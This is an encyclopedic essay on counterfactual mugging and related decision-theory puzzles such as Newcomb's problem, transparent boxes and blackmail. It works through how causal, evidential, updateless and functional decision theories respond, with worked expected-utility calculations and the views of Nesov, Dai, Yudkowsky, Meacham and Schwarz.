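# Counterfactual mugging and simulated copies as tests of decision theories

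## Predicted choices, updating and the decision rules being compared

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose given its beliefs and values. An honest and highly reliable predictor, usually named Omega, tosses a coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for money. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent a larger sum, but only if Omega predicted that the agent would pay after tails. The agent knows these rules and sees the coin land tails. Paying now gains it nothing, although a plan to pay might have looked attractive before the toss.

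Counterfactual mugging tests a procedure that people seldom have reason to question in ordinary decisions, in which an agent learns something, updates its probabilities, and picks the best option according to the updated probabilities. In variants of the case, the predictor may run a copy of the agent, or the coin toss may be a quantum event or an unknown mathematical fact. Rival decision rules start to disagree at different variants. Explaining where they disagree requires the notion of expected utility, an older puzzle about prediction, and the difference between choosing an act and choosing a policy.

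### Expected utility and Newcomb's problem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defines the expected utility of an act as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. An outcome's utility is a number that represents how much the agent values it. For example, suppose a student is deciding whether to study for an exam. Passing is worth 100 units to her, the effort of studying lowers her utility by 10, and her chance of passing is 0.9 if she studies and 0.4 if she does not. Studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80, and not studying has an expected utility of 0.4 × 100 = 40.

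The encyclopedia entry uses such a student to show how an argument from dominance, which favors an act because it comes out ahead in every possible state of the world, can fail. She might reason that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail, so she should not bother. The argument fails because studying changes how likely she is to pass. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* therefore requires the states in a decision table to be independent of the acts. Independence can mean either that the act has no causal influence on the state or that it is no evidence about the state. Both senses rule out the student's argument, but in Newcomb's problem they lead to different choices, and the difference is worth close to a million dollars.

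The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and Nozick (1969) was the first to discuss it in print, in *Newcomb’s Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces an open box holding $1,000 and a closed box, and may take the closed box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the choice. It put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected one-boxing, and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. The agent knows this and believes the forecast is almost certainly right.

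| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent chooses the act that would be the best news about how things turn out. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) calculate the expected utilities for a predictor that is right 99% of the time, treating each dollar as one unit of utility. Given that the agent takes one box, the closed box is full with probability 0.99, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Given that the agent takes both, the closed box is full with probability 0.01, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. An agent who follows EDT therefore takes one box.

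None of this requires a near-perfect predictor. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) considers a predictor that is right with probability R about both one-boxers and two-boxers, and derives the condition R × 1,000,000 > 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000 for one-boxing, which holds when R exceeds 0.5005. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) gives a more general condition that allows unequal accuracy: EDT favours one-boxing if the probability of an empty box is higher given two-boxing than given one-boxing by more than the ratio of the small prize to the large one, which is 0.001 here.

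Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent chooses the act with the best expected causal effects. The predictor has already finished, so nothing the agent does now can change what the closed box contains. If p is the agent's probability that the box is full, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. A CDT agent therefore takes both boxes, and the dominance argument that misled the student is sound here by CDT's standards.

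Philosophers remain divided over Newcomb's problem. One-boxers point out that people who reason as they do leave with the million. Causal theorists answer that the problem rewards irrationality, and that even an agent who one-boxes and collects the million would have had $1,000 more by taking both. They also offer the smoking lesion problem as a case where following the evidence looks foolish. In it, a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and usually gives them a fatal cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Smoking is evidence of the lesion, so a simple evidential reasoner abstains, giving up a pleasure without lowering the risk of cancer. Defenders of EDT have refined it so that the agent smokes, but Yudkowsky and Soares note that an agent following the refined versions also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

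Both sides can agree with Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) that a causal reasoner would irrevocably resolve to one-box if it could do so before the predictor examines it, because the resolution would cause the predictor to fill the box. Once the predictor has finished examining it, the same reasoner with the same values wishes it could take both boxes. It has learned nothing surprising in between, but it can no longer affect the prediction. In counterfactual mugging, the agent also learns how the coin fell, which is a second reason its later choice may differ from its plan.

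### Choosing an act and choosing a policy

Updating means replacing prior probabilities with probabilities conditional on what one has observed. Write w for a possible world (a complete way things might be), P(w) for its prior probability, o for the agent's observation and u for utility. An agent who updates and then chooses picks the act a that maximises

Σ_w P(w | o) × u(a, w).

A policy is a rule that fixes an act for each thing the agent might observe. An agent who chooses a policy picks the policy π that maximises

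Σ_w P(w) × u(π, w),

and then does whatever π lays down for the observation it has in fact made. The second sum is an *ex ante* one: it uses the probabilities from before the observation, and includes worlds that the observation has since ruled out.

The choice between these formulas makes no difference in everyday decisions. Suppose rain and dry weather are equally likely, and an agent looks at a barometer before going out. The barometer reads low on 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones, and otherwise reads high. Carrying an umbrella is worth 6 in any weather. Going without is worth 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains.

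An agent who updates on a low reading gives rain a probability of 0.8. The umbrella is then worth 6 and going without is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, so it takes the umbrella. After a high reading the probability of rain is 0.2, going without is worth 8, and the umbrella stays at home. An agent who chooses a policy compares four of them by the prior:

| Policy | Expected utility by the prior |
|---|---|
| Always take the umbrella | 6 |
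| Never take it | 5 |
| Take it on a low reading only | 7 |
| Take it on a high reading only | 4 |

The best policy prescribes, for each reading, the same act that updating picks out. This is no accident of the numbers. What the agent gets in a given world depends only on the act it performs there, and so only on what the policy lays down for the observation it makes in that world. One can therefore sort the worlds by observation and rewrite the policy sum as

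Σ_o P(o) × [Σ_w P(w | o) × u(π(o), w)].

Each bracket contains the act for only one observation, so maximizing each bracket separately maximizes the total. Each bracket is also the first formula again, applied to one observation. Here the low and high readings each have probability 0.5, so the total is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 8 = 7.

A predictor breaks this separation because it responds to what the agent *would* do on some observation, even if the agent never makes that observation. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a version of Newcomb's problem, due to Gary Drescher, in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts in the million if and only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 behind. An agent who sees a full box and updates knows that the million is there, and takes $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000. CDT and EDT agree on this, since the act is no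 longer evidence about what the box contains. If the predictor is again 99% accurate, a policy of always taking both boxes is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. A policy of leaving the $1,000 when the box is full and taking it when the box is empty is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. The agent's response to a full box affects its payoff even in worlds where it finds the box empty, but an agent that has updated on seeing a full box no longer considers those worlds.

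Copies of the agent raise a similar problem. If another process has the same evidence as the agent and decides the same way, one choice takes effect in several places within a single world. The agent may also be unable to tell which of those places it is in.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, call the second method policy selection and motivate it with a blackmail story. A researcher who can predict an artificial agent from its source code has written a virus that, if released, will cost them both at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million within a day. The researcher is very risk-averse and releases the virus only if quite sure that the agent would pay. Once the virus is out, a causal reasoner pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million or more. A policy selector refuses, because a policy of refusing prevents the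 attack that a policy of paying would invite.

Soares and Fallenstein accept that conditioning on the observation is usually the best policy. They argue that policy selectors outperform wherever the two methods differ, because a policy selector can always adopt the policy of acting as if it had updated, while an agent who updates cannot always act as a policy selector would. If "outperform" means a higher average under the prior, this is true almost by definition, because the maximum over all policies cannot be lower than the value of any one of them. The harder question is why an agent should still care about that average after its observation has ruled out some of the worlds included in it. This question is easy to overlook in the blackmail story, because an agent known to refuse will never face the virus if the prediction is right. In counterfactual mugging, the agent may see tails even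 if the prediction is right.

The policy formula also does not specify what u counts. In the comments on *SUDT*, an online post that sets out a simplified form of policy selection, a reader objected that an agent might care only about the world it finds itself in. For such an agent, the worlds its observation has ruled out add the same amount to the policy sum whatever it does, so the formula can lead to the same act as updating. The post's author replied that a decision theory takes the agent's values as given, but granted that updating might be re-described as a feature of the utilities and that this possibility needed an answer. Comparisons between the two formulas therefore assume that the agent values a given prize equally in every world.

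### The rules under test

The usual form of CDT updates on the agent's observation before comparing acts. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) write the quantity it maximises as E[U | do(a), o], the expected utility given the observation o and an outside intervention that sets the act to a. The intervention cuts the link between the act and whatever in the agent's make-up produced it, so the act carries no information about earlier predictions.

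EDT also updates on the observation, but it treats the act as further evidence and ranks acts by E[U | a, o]. In the first formula above, this replaces the weight P(w | o) with P(w | o, a). EDT can therefore differ from CDT only when the act gives evidence about something the observation leaves uncertain.

Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent chooses the policy that is best according to the prior and then does what that policy specifies for its present observation. Soares and Fallenstein trace UDT to two ideas, policy selection and the principle that an agent should reason as if it were choosing the output of its decision algorithm wherever that algorithm runs. For example, suppose two identical agents play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. An agent following UDT cooperates, because its twin runs the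 same algorithm and must give the same answer.

Functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT, grew out of Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory. The agent asks which output of its decision function would have the best results, and those results include the behaviour of anything that computes or accurately models the same function. This lets it one-box in Newcomb's problem and still smoke in the lesion case, because a predictor models the agent's reasoning and a lesion does not. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that chooses among policies, which is very close to UDT. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the FDT agent one-boxes in the transparent-box case because it refuses to condition on the observation, not because it treats algorithms specially; an updateless version of CDT would do the same. Both UDT and FDT need an account of what would follow if a fixed algorithm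 returned an output that it does not in fact return, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no one has a satisfactory general method for working this out.

Under the many-worlds rule, an agent chooses the option with the best outcome summed over all the branches that physically exist, where a branch is one way things can go after the toss. The rule is named after the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs, each in a branch with its own weight. Unlike UDT, the rule gives no weight to a branch that was merely possible.

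Finally, an agent may keep CDT and add the belief that it could be the simulation the predictor uses to make its forecast. Its choice might then cause the forecast, and Neal argues that even a causal reasoner should therefore take one box if the predictor works by simulating people's thoughts. The strength of this argument depends on the agent's self-locating belief, meaning how likely it thinks it is to be the simulated copy rather than the original, and on whether a copy cares what the original receives.

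## Counterfactual mugging with an ordinary coin

Vladimir Nesov introduced counterfactual mugging in a short online post, *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega tells an agent that it has just tossed a fair coin, that the coin landed tails, and that it has therefore decided to ask the agent for $100. The agent's choice will affect nothing else in the world. Omega adds that after heads it would have given the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 after tails. Omega can work out how the agent would respond to the request even if it never makes it.

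| | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Agent who would pay after tails | +$10,000 | −$100 |
| Agent who would refuse after tails | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, each column has a probability of 0.5, so a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth $0. After tails, only the right-hand column is possible, so paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0.

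The agent has nothing to decide after heads, yet its payoff there depends on what it would do after tails, which breaks the separation that held in the barometer example. If π(tails) is the act that the agent's policy lays down for tails, the policy sum is

0.5 × u(π(tails), heads) + 0.5 × u(π(tails), tails).

The same act appears in both terms, so the agent cannot maximise them separately. Paying lowers the second term but raises the first by far more. The result does not depend on treating dollars as utility. An agent with $50,000 whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth would still gain about 91 times as much utility from the prize as it would lose by paying.

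### What the stipulations rule out

Each detail of the story removes an easy reason for paying or for refusing. The fair coin gives the agent a definite prior. The coin need not be exactly fair. If heads has probability h, paying is the better policy whenever h × $10,000 exceeds (1 − h) × $100, which is true for any h above 1/101. But an agent that suspected Omega of using a coin that always lands tails would have no reason to pay under any of the rules.

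Because Omega is honest, the agent can't refuse on the grounds that the story is probably a lie. If a stranger in the street told the same story, the agent could refuse for that reason without settling any question in decision theory. One reader of Nesov's post replied "I don't believe you" when another commented as Omega and asked everyone for $100.

The condition that nothing else will change excludes gratitude, reputation and any later reward. Another reader tried to make the case more realistic with a story about a neighbour, Bob. While you are out, Bob spends $100 of his own money to buy you one of the last two tickets in a lottery with a $10,000 prize. The ticket loses, and Bob asks for his $100 back. Some readers thought you owed him the money and that the two cases were exactly alike. Others replied that repaying Bob is an investment in a long friendship and encourages him to do similar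 favours. They also noted that Bob might have handed over a winning ticket even if you were the sort of person who would not reimburse him for a losing one. If so, the story lacks the central feature of Nesov's case, which is that the prize depends on your policy.

Nesov also specifies that the deal is unique and that the agent will never see Omega again. If Omega instead returned tomorrow for one more game and based its prediction on what the agent did today, the agent would have a causal reason to pay. Paying $100 now could raise the expected value of tomorrow's game by up to 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000, and a causal reasoner would pay for that reason alone.

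The last stipulation concerns commitment. An agent that knew of the game beforehand could sign a contract with a third party under which it loses $1,000 if it ever refuses Omega's request. After tails it would then pay $100 to avoid losing $1,000, and Omega would predict this. A causal reasoner would gladly sign, provided that Omega had not yet made its prediction. Nesov's agent has no such opportunity, because it first hears of the game when it hears the result. (A postscript deals with the many-worlds interpretation by supposing that the coin lands tails in almost every branch.)

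The agent therefore never knew the rules without also knowing the outcome, which is the position from which paying looks good. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which cites Nesov as the source of the case, cautions that UDT only makes sense if the earlier self can foresee all possible situations. Readers of the original post raised a related difficulty by imagining a second being, "No-mega", which is as honest as Omega and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega's request. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega with probability 1 − p. A policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33.

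One reply was that an agent facing Omega has no reason to take No-mega seriously. But this relies on what the agent has observed, and another reader objected that an updateless agent is not supposed to do that. A better reply was that a third being, which rewards those who would pay, is about as likely as No-mega, so the two roughly cancel. The $4,950 calculation and those below avoid the issue because their prior takes Omega and its rules as given, with only the coin uncertain.

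### How accurate the predictor must be

Nesov's Omega makes no mistakes, but a much weaker predictor would do. Let a be the probability that Omega predicts correctly, and suppose it is the same for agents who would pay and agents who would refuse. An agent who would pay receives the prize after heads if Omega is right about it, so its policy is worth 0.5 × a × $10,000 − $50. An agent who would refuse receives the prize only if Omega is wrong about it, so its policy is worth 0.5 × (1 − a) × $10,000. The payer's advantage is the difference between the two,

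0.5 × (2a − 1) × $10,000 − $50,

which is positive when a exceeds 0.505.

| Accuracy a | Policy of paying | Policy of refusing | Payer's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4,950 | $0 | $4,950 |
| 0.99 | $4,900 | $50 | $4,850 |
| 0.9 | $4,450 | $500 | $3,950 |
| 0.6 | $2,950 | $2,000 | $950 |
| 0.505 | $2,475 | $2,475 | $0 |
| 0.5 | $2,450 | $2,500 | −$50 |

Omega may predict payers and refusers with different accuracy. Paying then has the higher expected value if the probability that Omega predicts payment is more than 0.01 ($100/$10,000) higher for a payer than for a refuser. The condition for one-boxing in Newcomb's problem has the same form, with a ratio of 0.001. In July 2009 Yudkowsky restated the mugging so that Omega asks for $1,000 and the prize is $1,000,000. With those sums, both problems have a threshold of 0.001, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.5005 when the predictor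 is equally accurate for both kinds of agent.

An agent could estimate Omega's accuracy, a, from past rounds of Newcomb's problem, but not from past rounds of counterfactual mugging. Every round of Newcomb's problem produces both a prediction and a choice, which an observer can compare. In counterfactual mugging, if the coin lands tails, the observer sees whether the person pays but not what Omega predicted. If it lands heads, the observer sees whether Omega awards the prize but not whether the person would have paid. The agent's confidence in Omega has to come from elsewhere, such as Omega's record in other games.

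Once an agent has updated on the coin landing tails, Omega's accuracy a no longer affects its decision, because paying leaves it $100 worse off whether Omega predicts perfectly or guesses.

### Earlier cases

At least two people had described similar cases before Nesov. In 2007, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran reported one he had heard from Josh von Korff, then a physics graduate student at Berkeley. Each day, a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god on the road. The traveller may give the beggar a penny, and the god gives the traveller a gold coin if and only if the traveller would have given a penny to a beggar that day. If the two meetings are equally likely and a gold coin is worth 1,000 pennies, a policy of giving is worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 1 = 499.5 pennies a day. But a traveller who has just met the beggar and cares only about money gains nothing by giving.

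Von Korff wanted a procedure by which an agent would take one box in Newcomb's problem and still smoke in the smoking lesion case. He proposed planning all one's future decisions to maximise expected utility as judged now, then sticking to the plan. A traveller who follows this procedure gives the penny, which Easwaran found odd. Von Korff answered that if giving were the only way people could get food, everyone would see the generous doing well and generosity would spread.

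That answer relies on repetition, which Nesov excludes. The procedure also relies on planning ahead. A traveller who set out knowing about beggars and gods would have a plan for both, but an agent who first hears of the game after the coin lands tails would already believe tails when it starts planning, so it would plan to refuse. Soares and Fallenstein find the same limit in CDT. A causal reasoner able to rewrite itself would do so to handle prediction problems that start later, but would still do badly in any that had already begun.

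Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006) contains the other precursor, a stricter version of the transparent-box problem. As Yudkowsky describes it, the large box holds the million only if Omega predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind whether that box looked full or empty, and Omega errs 1% of the time. Suppose an error means that the large box is in the wrong state. An agent who would always leave the $1,000 behind can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. An agent who would leave it when the large box is full and take it when the box is empty can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990. Drescher argues that the first agent should leave the $1,000 behind even in the one case in a hundred when it finds the large box empty and so gets nothing.

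Drescher later compared the two cases in an online comment. In both, the agent gives up a small sum for the sake of a larger one that it would have received if a random event had gone the other way, and the argument for doing so uses the original probabilities. He thought Nesov's version was better because it needs one simulation of the agent instead of two, and because Omega tells the agent how the coin fell. In Drescher's own case, the agent has to infer from the empty box that something went wrong.

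### Which theories pay

A CDT agent refuses to pay. Once it conditions on tails, it assigns heads a probability of zero, so it is choosing only between losing $100 and losing nothing.

An EDT agent refuses at the same step. Paying is still evidence that Omega would have predicted payment, but the agent already knows that the coin landed tails, and Omega gives nothing on tails whatever it predicted. As with the transparent boxes, paying therefore gives the agent no evidence about how much money it will receive.

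An agent that doesn't update on the coin's result may still refuse to pay. Suppose a causal reasoner keeps the prior but regards the prediction as something its act cannot affect. Let q be its probability that Omega would predict payment. Paying is worth 0.5 × q × $10,000 − $50 and refusing is worth 0.5 × q × $10,000, so refusing is better by $50 whatever q is. The agent pays only if it keeps the prior and also treats the prediction as depending on its choice. With a perfect predictor, paying is then better by 0.5 × $10,000 − $50 = $4,950.

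| | Prediction held fixed | Prediction varies with the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Agent conditions on tails | −$100 | −$100 |
| Agent uses the prior | −$50 | +$4,950 |

MacDermott and colleagues classify decision theories along two similar lines. A theory is either updateful, meaning that it conditions on the observation, or updateless, and it is also evidential, causal or functional, which makes six theories. Agents following any of the three updateful theories refuse Omega's request, since they give no weight to heads. An updateless EDT agent pays, because a policy of paying is strong evidence that Omega will predict payment. An updateless CDT agent chooses a whole decision rule, so it can pay if Omega's prediction is a causal effect of that rule. It one-boxes in Newcomb's problem but still defects against an identical twin, because its decision does not cause the twin's. Soares and Fallenstein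 describe a version of their blackmail story in which the researcher predicts the agent from an old copy of its source code, and even a causal agent that chooses policies gives in. By the same reasoning, such an agent would refuse Omega if Omega had predicted its behavior from an old copy.

Yudkowsky listed the mugging in July 2009 among the problems his timeless decision theory could not solve. He first credited it to Drescher, and later added a correction naming Nesov. He thought the right answer was obviously yes, since an agent that expected to face many such requests would rewrite itself to grant them, but he wrote, "I don't have a general theory which replies 'Yes'." Timeless decision theory already allowed predictions to vary with the agent's choice, but in the mugging the agent knows how the coin fell by the time Omega asks for the money. Yudkowsky wanted the agent to decide as though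 it did not know, and then to carry out that decision despite knowing. He had no formal account of how a decision based on one state of knowledge could determine what an agent does in another.

### Wei Dai's proposal

Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the first statement of what became UDT, gave such an account the following month. It treats the agent as an algorithm, S, that receives a string containing all its memories and sensory data and returns an output. The world is a program that calls S at one or more points, and the agent may be unsure which program it is in. S works out how the programs it cares about would run for each output it could return on its present input, then returns the output that makes them run best on average.

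Dai writes the mugging as a program of this kind. The agent starts with a balance of $100. If the coin lands tails, the program calls S with the input "tails" and subtracts $100 if S returns "pay". If the coin lands heads, the program runs Omega's prediction routine on S and the input "tails" instead of calling S, and adds $10,000 if the routine returns "pay". If the routine is accurate, returning "pay" leaves the agent with $0 after tails and $10,100 after heads, an average of $5,050. Refusing leaves it with $100 either way, so paying is better by an average of $4,950, the same figure as Nesov's.

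No step in this calculation sets the probability of heads to zero. Dai's algorithm ignores a program only if that program never calls S with the present input and is logically independent of what S would return. In an ordinary decision, this has the same effect as updating. Dai illustrates it with an urn that holds five red and five white balls. Someone draws the balls one by one, and before each draw S states the probability that the ball will be red. A logarithmic rule scores its answers. The best output is always the share of red balls among those left, so S outputs 0.5 at first, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two, as a Bayesian would. In the mugging, the heads run never calls S with the input "tails", but Omega's routine depends on what S would return for that input, so S cannot ignore the heads run.

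To estimate how accurate Omega's routine is, S has to reason about what would follow from each output it could return. Dai leaves this to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that he does not specify. The weights of 0.5 also represent how much the agent cares about each run of the program, so an agent that cared only about the tails run could follow Dai's procedure exactly and keep its $100.

The first form of the procedure picks the best output for the input it has received. Dai revised this in 2010 so that the agent chooses a complete policy. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011) sets out the revised version, which is the policy formula given earlier except that the probability of each outcome may depend on the policy. The revision makes no difference in the mugging, where the agent has only one input to respond to.

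Dai credited Nesov with the idea of solving the case by not updating. Nesov had been arguing for this approach for months and had devised the mugging to show where it mattered. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), Yudkowsky acknowledged that Dai and Nesov "may have solved" one of his open problems. Philosophers had already explored parts of the idea. Soares and Fallenstein trace choosing whole policies back to David Gauthier in 1994, and note that Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne applied it to an infinite decision problem in 2004.

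FDT came later, and whether an FDT agent pays depends on how one reads the theory's formula. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares write down, an observation determines which variable the agent imagines changing, namely the output of its decision function for that observation. The agent does not condition on the observation, so heads keeps a probability of 0.5 in the calculation even after the agent sees tails. The agent then considers what would happen if its function returned "pay" on seeing tails. It would lose $100 after tails and win $10,000 after heads, so it pays.

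This assumes that the agent's model of the world does not already include the result of the toss. Yudkowsky and Soares's general description allows the model to be a probability distribution updated on everything the agent has seen so far. If the model has been updated on tails, heads has a probability of zero, and the same formula recommends refusing. MacDermott and colleagues' updateful FDT works this way. Yudkowsky and Soares evidently intend a model without the result, since they claim that FDT agents act as they would ideally have committed to act.

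## Whether to pay once the coin has landed tails

An agent that refuses to pay after tails may still think the deal was a good one. As the online reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* notes, agents following CDT or EDT refuse Omega when it asks, but would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand. This change of mind suggests an argument for paying:

1. Before the toss, an agent that knew the rules would bind itself to pay after tails.
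2. Its plan to pay already allowed for the coin landing tails.
3. A plan that was best beforehand stays rational to carry out as long as only foreseen things have happened.
4. So an agent that sees tails should pay.

An agent that refuses to pay has to reject one of the premises. Most of the dispute is about whether it remains rational to carry out a good plan, but the claim about what the agent would have done beforehand is also less certain than it seems.

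### What the agent would have planned

An EDT agent would bind itself to pay because the policy is worth $4,950. A CDT agent would bind itself only if its commitment could cause Omega's prediction. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor makes its prediction before the agent is born. A CDT agent in that position gains nothing by binding itself at any point in its life. If Omega had made its prediction that early, a CDT agent could reject the argument at its first step.

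A further problem is that Nesov's agent never had a chance to bind itself. The premise is about what it would have done if it had known the rules but not the result. A reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* tried to generalize this into a rule that you should take any action your past self would have committed to, given perfect knowledge and your present preferences. The reader then noticed that perfect knowledge would include how the coin was going to land, and a past self who knew that would have committed to refusing. Another reader said that, knowing what he knew when Omega asked, he would wish to have made no commitment to pay, and he asked why he should judge the matter from any other state of knowledge. The argument needs an imaginary earlier agent that knows the rules but not the result, and a reason why that agent's wishes should count.

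It is hard to deny that the plan allowed for tails, because its expected value of $4,950 already includes an even chance of losing $100. If you plan to drive to the coast and then hear that the road has flooded, you drop the plan because it assumed an open road. An agent that agreed to Omega's deal and then sees tails has no such reason to think it planned badly.

But foreseeing an event does not settle how to respond to it. The agent in the barometer example also planned for a low reading, and taking the umbrella, as planned, was still the best choice by the updated probabilities. In the mugging, the plan is to pay on tails, which the updated probabilities do not support. The argument therefore depends on the claim that the agent should follow the plan anyway.

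### Whether a good plan stays rational to carry out

In 2004 the philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne gave a reason to doubt this claim, although they were not discussing the mugging. In one of their cases, which Meacham retells, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them all to Eve within two minutes. The first piece is half the apple, and each later piece is half the size of the one before. The whole apple is worth 1 unit of utility to her, and each piece is worth its share of that. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden and lose 10 units.

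Eve believes that her decision about one piece doesn't affect her decisions about the others. If she will accept infinitely many others, refusing this one won't prevent her expulsion. If she will accept only finitely many others, taking this one won't get her expelled. Either way she does better by taking it. She reasons this way about every piece, accepts them all, and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, although she could have had 0 by refusing everything. If she could bind herself at the start to take only the first ten pieces, she would get about 0.999.

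Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne concluded that the ability to bind oneself can be very useful, but that an agent without it is not irrational. Meacham states the underlying idea as the Binding Principle: if a theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who cannot bind themselves, the result does not count against the theory. By this principle, the mugging does not count against CDT or EDT, because agents who follow them miss out on the $4,950 only when they have no contract to sign. A contract would be useful to these agents, but that does not make it rational for them to pay without one.

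Binding here means having an extra option, such as a contract, that leads straight to the outcome of a plan. It does not mean having a strong will. Meacham points out that a strong will would not help an agent that always follows standard decision theory, because the agent could not carry out a plan that the theory forbids. The contract in Nesov's story works differently, because its penalty makes it right to pay even after updating on tails.

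Meacham rejects the Binding Principle by comparing it with a similar defence of CDT. In a case called Death in Damascus, a man will die if he is in the city written in Death's appointment book. Death wrote the entry weeks ago, after reliably predicting whether the man would be in Damascus or Aleppo. If the man decides on Damascus, he has reason to think that Death will be there and that Aleppo is safer, and the reverse if he decides on Aleppo. He could escape this instability, and survive half the time, by letting a device that Death cannot predict choose for him. But a man without the device still needs advice, and Meacham thinks it does not help CDT that its advice would be better if he had one. Likewise, telling Eve that she would be fine if she could bind herself only tells her that she would be fine in some other situation.

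He does accept a weaker principle. If every decision rule led to a bad result unless the agent could bind itself, the result would not count against any particular rule. But some rules avoid Eve's result without binding, and he constructs one, which he calls cohesive decision theory. Let s be a strategy that assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face. Its value is

Σ_w ic(w : s) × iu(w),

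where ic is the agent's initial credence function, iu is its initial utility function, and ic(w : s) is the initial probability of world w on the supposition that the agent follows s. This supposition can be evidential or causal. The agent finds the best strategy and performs the act that the strategy assigns to its present situation.

Suppose the agent initially assigned probability r to ever facing Omega's game. On the evidential version, a strategy of paying after tails is worth r × $4,950 more than an otherwise identical strategy of refusing, which is positive however small r is. The agent therefore pays, even if it has never thought about Omega before, and it needs no willpower or earlier promise to do so. On the causal version, it pays if its strategy would have caused Omega's prediction.

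Meacham considers the objection that an agent should do what is reasonable by its current credences, not its initial ones. He replies that if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by current credences, the objection assumes that cohesive decision theory is false. He thinks the theory should be judged by whether its advice is good overall, and he admits that some of its advice is odd. For example, suppose that for an alcoholic, an evening at the local bar is worth 10 if she stays sober and −20 if she gets drunk, while staying at home is worth 5. If she is 90% sure that she would drink, going has an expected utility of 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 20 = −17. According to cohesive decision theory, she should still go, because the best strategy is to go and not drink.

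Meacham's argument is more convincing about Eve than about the mugging. Eve really is expelled, so everyone can agree that something has gone wrong. An agent that refuses Omega after tails ends the day with $100 more than an agent that pays, and its loss lies entirely in an outcome that did not occur. To count this as a bad result of updating, one must already think that the other outcome matters. (There are also cases in which an agent that updates loses money however the coin falls, and these are closer to Eve's.)

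### The case for refusing

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and later published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines that you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and that a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good, though not infallible, at predicting who will pay, and you are certain that nothing like this will happen to you again. An FDT agent refuses, because agents who refuse are less likely to face blackmail. Schwarz calls this advice "insane", because you are already facing blackmail and can no longer choose to avoid it. Similarly, once the coin has landed tails, you can no longer get the $10,000.

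Schwarz does not think this proves much. His intuition about the case is the opposite of Yudkowsky and Soares's, and he grants that neither side can establish its view from neutral premises. He objects more to the claim that FDT agents do better, since this depends on which agents one compares. Among people who have already received a blackmail threat, those who pay $1 do far better than those who are ruined. FDT agents do better only if one also counts the threats they never receive.

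The mugging involves the same choice of which agents to compare. Agents who refuse are $100 ahead among those that have seen tails, but agents who would pay are ahead by $4,950 on average among all who play. Unlike the blackmailer, Omega tosses the coin whatever the agent is like, so agents who would pay see tails just as often as agents who would refuse, and their whole advantage comes from the money Omega gives them after heads.

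Each side can accuse the other of arguing in a circle. If a payer says that paying does better on average, the refuser can answer that the average includes the heads outcome, and that they disagree about whether that outcome still matters. If a refuser says that paying can only lose money, the payer can answer that this ignores the heads outcome without giving a reason.

Schwarz agrees that an engineer who wanted to build a successful agent should consider the agent's whole life, not just its current situation. He doubts that the engineer would always choose FDT, since someone might set out to punish FDT agents. He also suggests that the engineer could make an agent resist blackmail by changing what it cares about. A CDT agent with enough pride would rather expose a blackmailer than submit. In the same way, an engineer could build a CDT agent that is willing to give up more than $100 to keep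 its side of a fair bargain. It would pay after tails because it preferred to, and a reliable Omega would reward it after heads. This is a good answer to the engineer's problem, but it leaves open what an agent that cares only about money should do.

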